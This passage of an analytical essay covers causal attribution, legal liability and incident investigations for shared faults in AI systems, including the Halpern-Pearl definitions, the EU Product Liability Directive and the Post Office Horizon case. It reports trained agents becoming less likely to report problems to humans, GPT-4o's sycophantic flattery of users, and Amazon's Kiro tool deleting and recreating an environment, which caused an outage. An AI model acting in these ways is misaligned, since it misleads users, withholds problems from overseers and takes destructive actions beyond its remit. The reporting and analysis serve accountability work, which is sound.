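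The team's average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training still rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over 200 training steps. The agents also learned to check each other's work more often, and the share of runs with a review rose from 40 to 67 percent.

This works because useful habits appear more often in successful runs, while luck averages out over many attempts. If the agents' luck is independent, detecting the same improvement takes nine times as many results with nine agents as with one, but a training run can produce that many. Because the agents share one model, there is no need to identify which agent to change.

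The experiment shows that a shared reward can be enough, but not that it works better than separate credit. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, trained only the coordinating agent, partly because they thought the credit would be ambiguous. Working as a team also helped less than it first appears. A single Avalon agent allowed to write as much text as a whole team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain, and teams did not help with coding.

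A shared reward also improves only the behavior it measures. As training went on, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the reward didn't encourage reporting, though their experiments did not isolate the cause.

Institutions seldom have the conditions that made this training possible. Zarov and colleagues had a numerical score for every task, could run tasks repeatedly in 147 simulated environments, and controlled the model, the tasks and the reward. A firm sets one investment budget a year, and its board may not agree on whether a three-year investment succeeded. When several hundred firms use one model, its developer can change the model but may never see the results of their investments. Each firm sees its own results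 and can stop using the model, but cannot correct it for everyone else.

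## When a shared bias counts as the cause of a harm

Under the but-for test, something is a cause of a result if the result would not have occurred without it. When several people follow the same bad advice, the advice can pass this test even if none of their individual decisions does.

### Three reviewers and one model

Suppose three reviewers assess a research grant application, and two rejections are enough to refuse it. All three consult the same AI model, which wrongly advises rejection, and all three follow the advice.

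If any one reviewer had decided correctly, the other two would still have rejected the application, so no single reviewer's decision caused the refusal under the but-for test. The model's bias was a but-for cause, because the applicant would have received the grant if the model had given good advice and the reviewers had followed it.

An investigator who examines one reviewer at a time could miss this. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a similar case in which one event sets off two others, either of which is enough to produce the result. The first event is a but-for cause, but it seems to make no difference if the investigator follows one path and holds the other fixed. In the grant case, the applicant would still have lost if the model had advised only the first reviewer correctly. The same is true for the second reviewer and the third,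 so an investigator who checked each one separately would wrongly clear the model all three times.

The bias made no difference if two of the reviewers would have rejected the application anyway. Let *q* be the probability that a reviewer would have wrongly rejected it without the bias. If the reviewers judge independently, the probability that at least two would have done so is:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

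For a strong application with *q* = 0.2, this is about 10 percent, so the chance that the bias changed the result is about 90 percent. For a borderline application with *q* = 0.5, that chance is 50 percent.

### Could the reviewers be the real cause?

The model's bias was a cause of the refusal even though it was the reviewers' job to check the advice, because a result can have several but-for causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. Each is a but-for cause, since there would have been no fire without it. Similarly, the applicant would have received the grant if the model had been unbiased, or if two reviewers had checked its advice and noticed the mistake, so the bias and the reviewers' joint failure to check were both causes. One careful reviewer alone would have lost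 the vote.

The duty to check helps determine which omissions matter. Millions of people failed to check the model's advice, but only the three reviewers had a duty to. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a way to audit harm by teams of AI agents, links omissions to duties for this purpose. It also uses a legal test called NESS, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Any two of the rejections were enough to refuse the grant, and neither would have been enough alone, so all three reviewers' decisions were causes under this test.

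In ordinary speech, people often name a lasting condition as a cause. One of Halpern's examples of a statement about a particular cause is that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident. This usage counts against another objection, that a bias cannot cause anything because causes are events and a bias is only a tendency to give certain answers.

If the cause must be a single event, none of the model's three answers qualifies. The model gave one answer to each reviewer, and correcting any one answer would have changed nothing, so each answer fails the but-for test, just as each reviewer's decision does. The investigator has to look for an event that affected all three answers, such as the developer's decision to release the model without fixing the bias. That may be more useful to know anyway, because someone made that decision and could have made a different one.

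### Causes that make no difference alone

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation for cases like this. The investigator represents the relevant facts as variables and writes equations for how they affect each other. Let *B* be 1 if the model is biased and 0 if it is not. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ be 1 for each reviewer who rejects the application. Then:

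*R*₁ = *R*₂ = *R*₃ = *B*, and the office refuses the grant if *R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃ ≥ 2.

The investigator then looks for circumstances in which the result would have depended on the decision in question. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition, those circumstances can differ from what happened, within limits. If the second reviewer had accepted the application, the first reviewer's vote would have decided the result. The first reviewer's rejection was therefore a cause, and so were the other two.

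Halpern's 2015 version is stricter, because the investigator may hold other facts fixed as they were but may not change them. With the other two rejections fixed, the first reviewer's vote makes no difference, so it is not a cause by itself. Any two rejections together are a cause, so each rejection is part of a cause. The model's bias is a but-for cause, and Halpern proves that every but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions.

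Holding facts fixed helps when one cause acts before another can. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is the cause. The same reasoning applies if the grant office closes a file after two rejections and the third reviewer never votes. The first two rejections are causes, even though the third reviewer would have rejected the application too.

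The answer also depends on which facts the investigator includes. If the office's records contain only the votes, the equations will have no variable for the model, and the investigator cannot find that the model was a cause. Halpern makes the same point about an analysis of lung cancer that leaves out smoking. He sees this dependence as an advantage, because people can then argue about which description fits the facts better rather than about what "cause" means.

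### Why a unanimous mistake dilutes responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no definition into a matter of degree. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on a particular decision. If the decision is a cause, then:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1).

A factor that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of zero. In the 3–0 vote, one other reviewer has to change sides before the first reviewer's vote matters, so *k* = 1. If the vote had been 2–1, either rejection would have been decisive, and *k* would be zero.

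| Vote against the applicant | Each reviewer who rejected | Any reviewer who accepted | The model's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| 2–1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column assumes that every reviewer who rejected the application did so because of the bias.

The more people agree on a decision, the less responsible each of them is. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1 if the vote is 6–5, but 1/6 if it is 11–0. If 101 reviewers all rejected an application and 51 rejections were enough, each would have a responsibility of 1/51. But if they had all followed the same biased model, the bias would still have a responsibility of 1. An institution that adds reviewers to make its decisions safer may therefore only make each reviewer less responsible for the model's mistakes.

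Unlike Shapley values, these numbers do not divide up the harm. The three reviewers' responsibilities add up to 1.5, without counting the model.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before acting. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the model is wrong about the applicant, and expects the other two reviewers to follow the model. The reviewer's degree of blame for a wrongful refusal is then 0.04 × 1/2, or 0.02. If the grant office had warned the reviewers that the model was wrong about half of such applicants, the degree of blame would be 0.25.

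One can also calculate blame from what a person should have known. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor has no blame given what they believed, but a great deal if they should have known the risk and checked the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, a reviewer who ignored the office's warning could not reduce their blame by saying they didn't know. Chockler and Halpern leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, which also matter to moral judgment.

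### When only the failure rate is known

Investigators can sometimes work out how three reviewers would have voted without the bias, but often they know only that the bias raised the rate of some harm. A raised rate may be good evidence for a general claim, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", without showing that smoking caused a particular person's cancer.

Take the projects whose failure rate rises from 10 to 11 percent when a model recommends low budgets. The share of failures attributable to the bias is:

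(0.11 − 0.10) / 0.11 = 1/11, or about 9 percent.

If a shared bias toward low budgets causes 1,100 of 10,000 projects to fail instead of 1,000, and each failure costs $1 million, the bias does $100 million of harm. Yet the owner of any one failed project can show only a 9 percent chance that the bias caused the failure. If the law requires each owner to prove that the bias more likely than not caused the failure, all 1,100 will lose.

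The 9 percent figure assumes that 10 percent of these same projects would have failed without the bias, and that the bias prevented no failures. The first assumption requires a fair comparison group. The second matters because if low budgets ruined 300 projects but saved 200 others by discouraging waste, the net rise would still be 100, but the bias would have caused 300 of the 1,100 failures, or 27 percent. In principle, it could have caused all 1,100 while preventing the 1,000 that would otherwise have occurred. So if the comparison is fair, the rates show that the bias caused at least 9 percent of the failures, but they do not set a useful upper limit.

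Researchers can also miss harm when a decision only makes a failure happen sooner. If a low budget makes a project fail in its second year instead of its fourth, a researcher who counts failures at the five-year mark will see no difference, although the owner lost two years of income.

Finally, 9 percent is an average, and a particular owner may know more about their own project. Suppose all the extra failures occur in the 500 projects that were already short of capacity, where the failure rate rises from 10 to 30 percent. The attributable share is then 67 percent for those projects and zero for the rest. An owner who can show that a failed project belonged to this group has a much stronger claim.

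### Doubled risks and market shares

Courts have faced the same problem with drugs and toxic chemicals. If exposure more than doubles a risk, more than half of the cases among exposed people are attributable to it, provided the same assumptions hold. Some American courts have therefore treated a doubled risk as the point at which statistics can show that exposure more likely than not caused a claimant's illness. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court applied this standard to claims that a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects.

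The threshold can produce odd results. If the model's bias raised the failure rate from 10 to 19 percent, it would account for 47 percent of failures, and the developer might owe nothing for the 900 extra failures in 10,000 projects. If the rate rose to 21 percent, the bias would account for 52 percent, and the developer might have to pay for all 2,100 failures, although the bias caused only 1,100.

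The Supreme Court of California adopted a different solution in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said that she had been injured because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and *Beyond Enterprise Liability in DES Cases* recounts that she could not identify which one had made the DES her mother took. By four votes to three, the court allowed her to sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each could be liable in proportion to its share of sales unless it proved that it could not have made the drug in question. In a later case, the court decided that a company with 10 percent of national DES sales did not have a substantial share.

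Market-share liability would fit some cases of shared bias. For example, an applicant might know that a biased screening model rejected them but not which of several similar models the employer used. The owners of the low-budget projects, however, know whose model they used but not whether it caused their failure. A court could adapt the idea by making the developer pay each owner 1/11 of their loss. The total would equal the harm the bias caused, but 1,000 owners would receive money for failures it did not cause, and the 100 owners whose failures it did cause would recover only about 9 percent of their losses.

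### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and eases the burden of proof in some cases. It covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December. The 1985 directive continues to cover only products marketed before 9 December, so without the correction neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day.

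The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its introductory recitals explain that this includes AI systems, whether people install them or use them online. An AI system that its developer substantially modifies counts as newly marketed on the date of the change. Information does not count as a product, so people could dispute whether bad advice from a model is a software defect or merely information.

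Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself, a product damaged by a defective component that its manufacturer built in or approved, and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

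Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and nuclear accidents that international conventions cover.

The firms with low budgets therefore cannot use the directive, and the grant applicant probably cannot either, because losing a grant is an economic loss. But if the three reviewers were doctors who followed a biased model's advice and refused a patient an operation, and the patient's health suffered, the patient might have a claim against the developer.

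The patient would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the developer has to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider the developer's trade secrets. The developer can similarly request evidence from the patient.

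The court must also presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The model was defective | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or the patient shows that the model broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm or caused the harm through an obvious malfunction in normal use |
| The defect caused the harm | The patient has established the defect, and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with it |
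| Either or both of these | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that the fact in question is likely |

According to the recitals, a patient can rely on the last of these rules without explaining how the AI system works. A court can also find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, a patient who proves a defect in one version of a model could help everyone else that version harmed.

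These rules may not help a patient whose only evidence is that injuries rose from 10 to 11 percent. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, but a 9 percent chance that the defect caused the injury would be hard to call likely. A patient who had proved the defect could argue that the injury was typical of it. The developer could then use the same statistics to argue that ten out of eleven such injuries would have happened anyway. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide such a case.

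The developer could not reduce its liability to the patient by blaming the doctors for failing to check the advice, because a third party's act or omission does not affect what a manufacturer owes. The patient's own fault can reduce the liability. The developer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law removes this defence. The defence might seem to cover a bias that shows up in records only when tens of thousands are pooled, but it would be weaker if someone could have found the bias by giving the model two versions of the same case.

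Late results create a further difficulty because claims have time limits. The patient must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI in September 2022. The law would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation for damage by AI systems and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk ones, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It would also have made it easier to sue over discrimination by AI in recruitment, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025). The Product Liability Directive leaves that kind of harm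 to other laws.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and published the formal notice that October. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission cited the lack of any foreseeable agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's existing AI Act was enough. For now, a rejected applicant has to rely on other laws, such as national rules on discrimination.

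### The problem of many hands

Even without a lawsuit, an institution may want to know who should answer for a mistake. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. He defended holding individuals responsible for their own contributions instead of automatically blaming the person in charge or the whole organization. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the problem to software, where many people write and combine the code and everyone involved can blame the computer.

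Some definitions of responsibility leave nobody to blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) imagines two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant. Under its definition, neither is responsible if one or both release the pollutant, because neither could have guaranteed a clean river while the other was free to pollute. This is stricter than the but-for test, which would identify the polluter if only one factory released its waste. The three reviewers could make the same excuse, since none of them could have saved the application alone.

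One reply is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for software producers, under which an injured person would not have to prove negligence but would still have to prove that the software caused the injury. An institution can also give someone a duty that does not depend on any harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses an example. The code calls on companies that provide general-purpose AI models to allocate four responsibilities for serious, large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The companies also have to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

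The grant office could do something similar on a small scale by putting one person in charge of testing the model on old applications every few months and reporting any bias. If that person skipped the tests, the office could hold them accountable without proving that any particular applicant had missed out on a grant because of the bias. If they ran the tests properly and still missed a small bias, blaming them for a bad result would be outcome bias. The office would also have to give them access to the model's answers and the reviewers' votes, which they would need to do the job.

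## How companies, inquiries and incident registers have traced shared faults

Four examples show how people have searched for a fault that reached many users through one system. Three involve AI, and the fourth involves accounting software that led the British Post Office to blame its own branch managers. To compare them, it helps to ask who held the records, whether anyone could compare affected cases with unaffected ones, who gained from which explanation, and how long the search took.

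### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please people even when this was bad for them. For example, it fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all.

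OpenAI held all the records and had compared the new version with the old one in an A/B test before the release. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released the update anyway because of the positive results, and calls this the wrong decision.

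An A/B test is a sound comparison only for the outcome it measures. People often approve of flattery, so a test that counts approval can give a flattering model a higher score. Testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in that misleading result.

OpenAI identified the update as the problem within a few days of its release. It watched the early results for two days, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Because the old version was still available, OpenAI could remove the fault before it understood the cause.

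Working out which part of the update was responsible was harder. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Fully separating the effects of three changes would have required training and testing all eight combinations, which OpenAI did not report doing.

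Nobody outside OpenAI could check this account against the training records. Blaming several interacting changes also makes a company look better than blaming a single careless decision, although OpenAI admitted that it had made a bad decision too.

### Three faults at once

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company began an investigation in late August and found three separate faults:

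- From 5 August, it sent some requests to servers that it had set up for much longer conversations.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally produced very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- From 26 August, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, which is software that translates programs for a particular kind of chip. The model sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word.

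The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Complaints surged, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

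When faults overlap, the symptoms of one can make a correct explanation of another look wrong. Suppose an engineer suspects that the misdirected requests are to blame. People whose requests went to the right server might also report seeing Thai characters. Their reports would seem to refute the engineer's theory, but a second fault produced the characters. Anthropic found that each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so together the reports looked like random decline.

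Anthropic held the records, but its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if users had not submitted them as feedback. Its tests were also too noisy to reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause.

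The company fixed the first fault on its main servers on 4 September, 30 days after it began, and withdrew the code that caused the others between 2 and 12 September. It could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

Much the same thing happened the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

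| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| A new instruction told Claude to keep its answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

The first was a deliberate choice to make the tool faster, the second was a programming error, and the third had passed several weeks of testing. Each affected different users at different times, and together they again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments, one of them run only inside the company, made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

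Anthropic found the effect of the third change by removing lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. Like a difference reward, this method can reveal harm that a line causes only in combination with others, but it can miss harm that either of two lines would cause alone, because removing one leaves the other in place.

Sometimes a search finds several small faults and misses another. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool. A team spent a week testing one hypothesis after another and did not find one large cause. They linked users' reports to the hardware that had handled each conversation, and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. They also found a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, which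 affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside user, johnzfitch, reports finding another fault in January 2026. The user attributes it to a security change in a version released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and reported this cause 99 days after the release. OpenAI's failure to find a large cause was therefore weak evidence that it had found all the smaller ones.

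### A harmless habit that spread

A later OpenAI investigation dealt with something closer to a shared model bias, because each answer looked acceptable by itself. The company's models had started using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. The company noticed the increase at the time but did not find it especially alarming.

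The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared groups of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with this personality as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

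OpenAI then examined the training process by comparing answers to the same problem with and without the creatures. It found that the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour the answers with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI suggests happened partly because it reused the model's own answers as training data. Users without that personality were therefore an imperfect comparison group.

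OpenAI found the cause months after it first measured how often the model mentioned goblins, even though it controlled the model, the training data and the records of use. By then it had already started to train GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins often, so it had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

A word like "goblin" is also unusually easy to count, because a search can find it in millions of answers and almost nobody expects it in a spreadsheet. A budget that is 4 percent too low contains no such word to search for.

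### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with one of the outages, in December 2025, said it lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let an AI tool called Kiro make changes, and the tool decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

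Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had set up access permissions incorrectly, and that the same could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only a service for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

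The two accounts disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. Amazon does not say in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, and could do so only because of the faulty permissions, then both the deletion and the permissions were but-for causes, since the outage required both. Amazon argues that any tool could have had the same accident, but this does not show how often a person with the same permissions would have made the same choice.

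A second dispute followed in March, after four serious outages in one week at Amazon's online shop. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025 and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) adds that CNBC also viewed internal documents with the original wording and reported the deletion.

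Amazon said only one of the outages involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems had allowed a user error to have a wider effect than it should have.

The note and Amazon's reply could both be accurate, since the note described a trend over several months and the reply covered outages within one week. An engineer can also make an AI-assisted change without using any code that AI wrote. The deletion does not show whether the note was accurate, because Amazon might have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or to correct a mistake in a draft.

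Amazon connects only one outage with the AI tool, and whether the tool caused it depends on what the engineer would have done without it. If the engineer would have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake, the tool made no difference. If the page was merely old and the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, the advice could have been a but-for cause, along with the engineer's decision to follow it and the lack of safeguards. Amazon has not published enough detail to tell which is true.

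No public comparison could settle whether AI raised the number of outages overall, because only Amazon could supply the share of all changes that engineers made with AI. Suppose eight of ten outages followed AI-assisted changes. If engineers made 80 percent of all changes with AI, this is what one would expect if AI made no difference. If they made only 40 percent with AI, those changes were six times as likely as other changes to lead to an outage.

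Amazon sells AI coding tools to its customers, as GeekWire points out, so blaming a user or a permission setting is better for its business than blaming the tool. News outlets gain from a dramatic story, and employees who dislike the pressure to use AI may have reason to emphasize its failures. These motives are reasons to want more evidence, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

Amazon's response could be useful whichever account is right. After the December outage, it required a second person to review access to live systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important retail systems, with two reviews before each change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but this is consistent with the report if the new reviews apply to every change.

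### The Post Office and its branch managers

Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software, which was not an AI system, shows how long an organization can mistake one shared fault for hundreds of separate ones. The Post Office introduced it from 1999. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. It prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* puts the number of subpostmasters seeking justice at more than 700.

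Each subpostmaster saw only one branch's accounts. Fujitsu kept a log of known software errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013, Second Sight, an investigation firm hired by the Post Office, reported that one fault had affected 62 branches and another 14. The country had about 12,000 branches, so even the larger fault affected only about one in 200. A subpostmaster who asked ten others about it would have had a 5 percent chance of finding anyone else affected.

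The Post Office gained financially from blaming the subpostmasters, who had to repay the missing money, and it also had prosecutions to protect. Notes of a 2010 meeting about the fault in the 62 branches include a warning that publicity could reduce confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its figures. Payne (2025) reports that the public inquiry later concluded that senior people had known the original system could make errors. Even so, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

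The courts made the problem worse because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence. Each conviction or repayment could then seem to confirm that the software was right and the subpostmasters were dishonest. This resembles the self-confirming error that Repenning and Sterman found among factory managers who blamed their workers.

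The pattern began to emerge when people compared cases. In 2009, *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, helped form a campaign group. Eventually, 555 claimants joined the High Court case *Bates v Post Office*.

Together, the claimants could afford a long case and a computer expert. The court process gave that expert access to Fujitsu's error records, which showed how particular faults could create false shortfalls. This benefit differed from that of the pooled project records discussed earlier. The claimants had all joined because they had problems, so their cases could not show how common shortfalls were in other branches.

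The Post Office's expert argued from statistics that faults in the Horizon software were too rare to explain much of the claimants' losses. Mr Justice Fraser rejected the calculation because its assumptions were unsupported. A low average rate across millions of monthly accounts is weak evidence about people who came forward because something had gone wrong. The calculation also needed an estimate of how many faults Horizon had, which the parties disputed.

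In December 2019, about 20 years after the Post Office introduced Horizon, the judge found that faults in the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that its original version was "not remotely robust". He did not decide how much of each claimant's loss came from a fault, and the parties settled before any trial could do so.

The criminal courts also did not have to trace each shortfall to a fault before overturning a conviction. In *R v Hamilton* (2021), the Court of Appeal overturned 39 of the 42 convictions before it because the prosecutions had depended on Horizon's figures and the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with them. In 2024, Parliament overturned hundreds more at once. Both decisions helped people whose records could no longer show exactly what had happened.

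The public inquiry began in 2020 and held 226 days of hearings. In July 2025, it published the first volume of its final report, which covers the effects on victims and their compensation. A year later, the inquiry's chair was still working on the remaining volumes (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office admits that it did not listen to subpostmasters.

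### Why some searches took days and another took decades

| Case | Who held the records | Comparison | Who gained from which explanation | Time to find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | New and old versions, but the tests did not measure flattery | OpenAI, from blaming an interaction more than a decision | Days for the update; its separate parts remain uncertain |
| Claude, 2025 | Anthropic, with limited access for engineers | Different servers, models and versions | Anthropic, from blaming technical bugs and not deliberate cuts in quality | About four to six weeks |
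| Amazon outages | Amazon | None published | Amazon, from blaming users; its critics, from blaming AI | No agreed cause |
| Horizon | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Almost none until claimants pooled their cases | The Post Office, from blaming subpostmasters | About 20 years |

OpenAI and Anthropic could change a suspected part and see what happened, and their customers could leave if the product stayed bad. The subpostmasters could not switch Horizon off in their own branches, and those who complained risked their livelihoods. Technical difficulty explains much less of the difference in how the faults were traced than these conditions do, since people inside Fujitsu had recorded many of Horizon's faults long before they came up in court.

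Published post-mortems probably make companies look better at tracing faults than they are. A company cannot write about a fault that nobody noticed, and it may prefer not to write about a fault it failed to explain. The faults in these accounts also had symptoms that users recognized, such as flattery or foreign characters, whereas people who receive a plausible but slightly low budget have no reason to complain.

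### How drug regulators find a suspect product

Drug regulators have long tried to find shared causes in scattered complaints. A doctor who sees one patient with an inflamed eye cannot tell whether a drug caused it. But if doctors across the country report suspected side effects to one register, the regulator can check whether eye inflammation appears unusually often in reports about one drug.

Evans, Waller and Davis described a simple way to do this in 2001, using reports to the British regulator. One of their examples was rifabutin, an antibiotic, and uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye:

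| | Reports of uveitis | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| All other drugs | 754 | 591,958 | 592,712 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that mention the reaction in each row:

PRR = (41 / 55) / (754 / 592,712) ≈ 586.

Uveitis made up 75 percent of reports about rifabutin, but only about 0.13 percent of reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second. Evans and colleagues considered a drug worth investigating if its PRR was at least 2, there were at least three reports of the reaction, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 suggested that the difference was not just chance. Meeting these criteria does not prove that the drug caused the reaction. Doctors may have reported more cases because they had read a warning, or the patients taking the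 drug may have had a disease that already made the reaction more likely.

Investigators can calculate the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) without knowing how many people took each drug, which makes it practical but limits what it can show. Suppose a register of AI complaints has 200 reports about model X, 30 of them about budgets that were too low, and 800 reports about other models, 40 of them about low budgets. The PRR is 0.15/0.05, or 3, so model X looks suspicious.

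Now add the number of budgets that each group of models helped to set:

| | Budgets set with model X | Budgets set with other models | Low-budget reports per 10,000: X / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X is widely used | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3 / 4 |
| Model X is little used | 20,000 | 180,000 | 15 / 2.2 |

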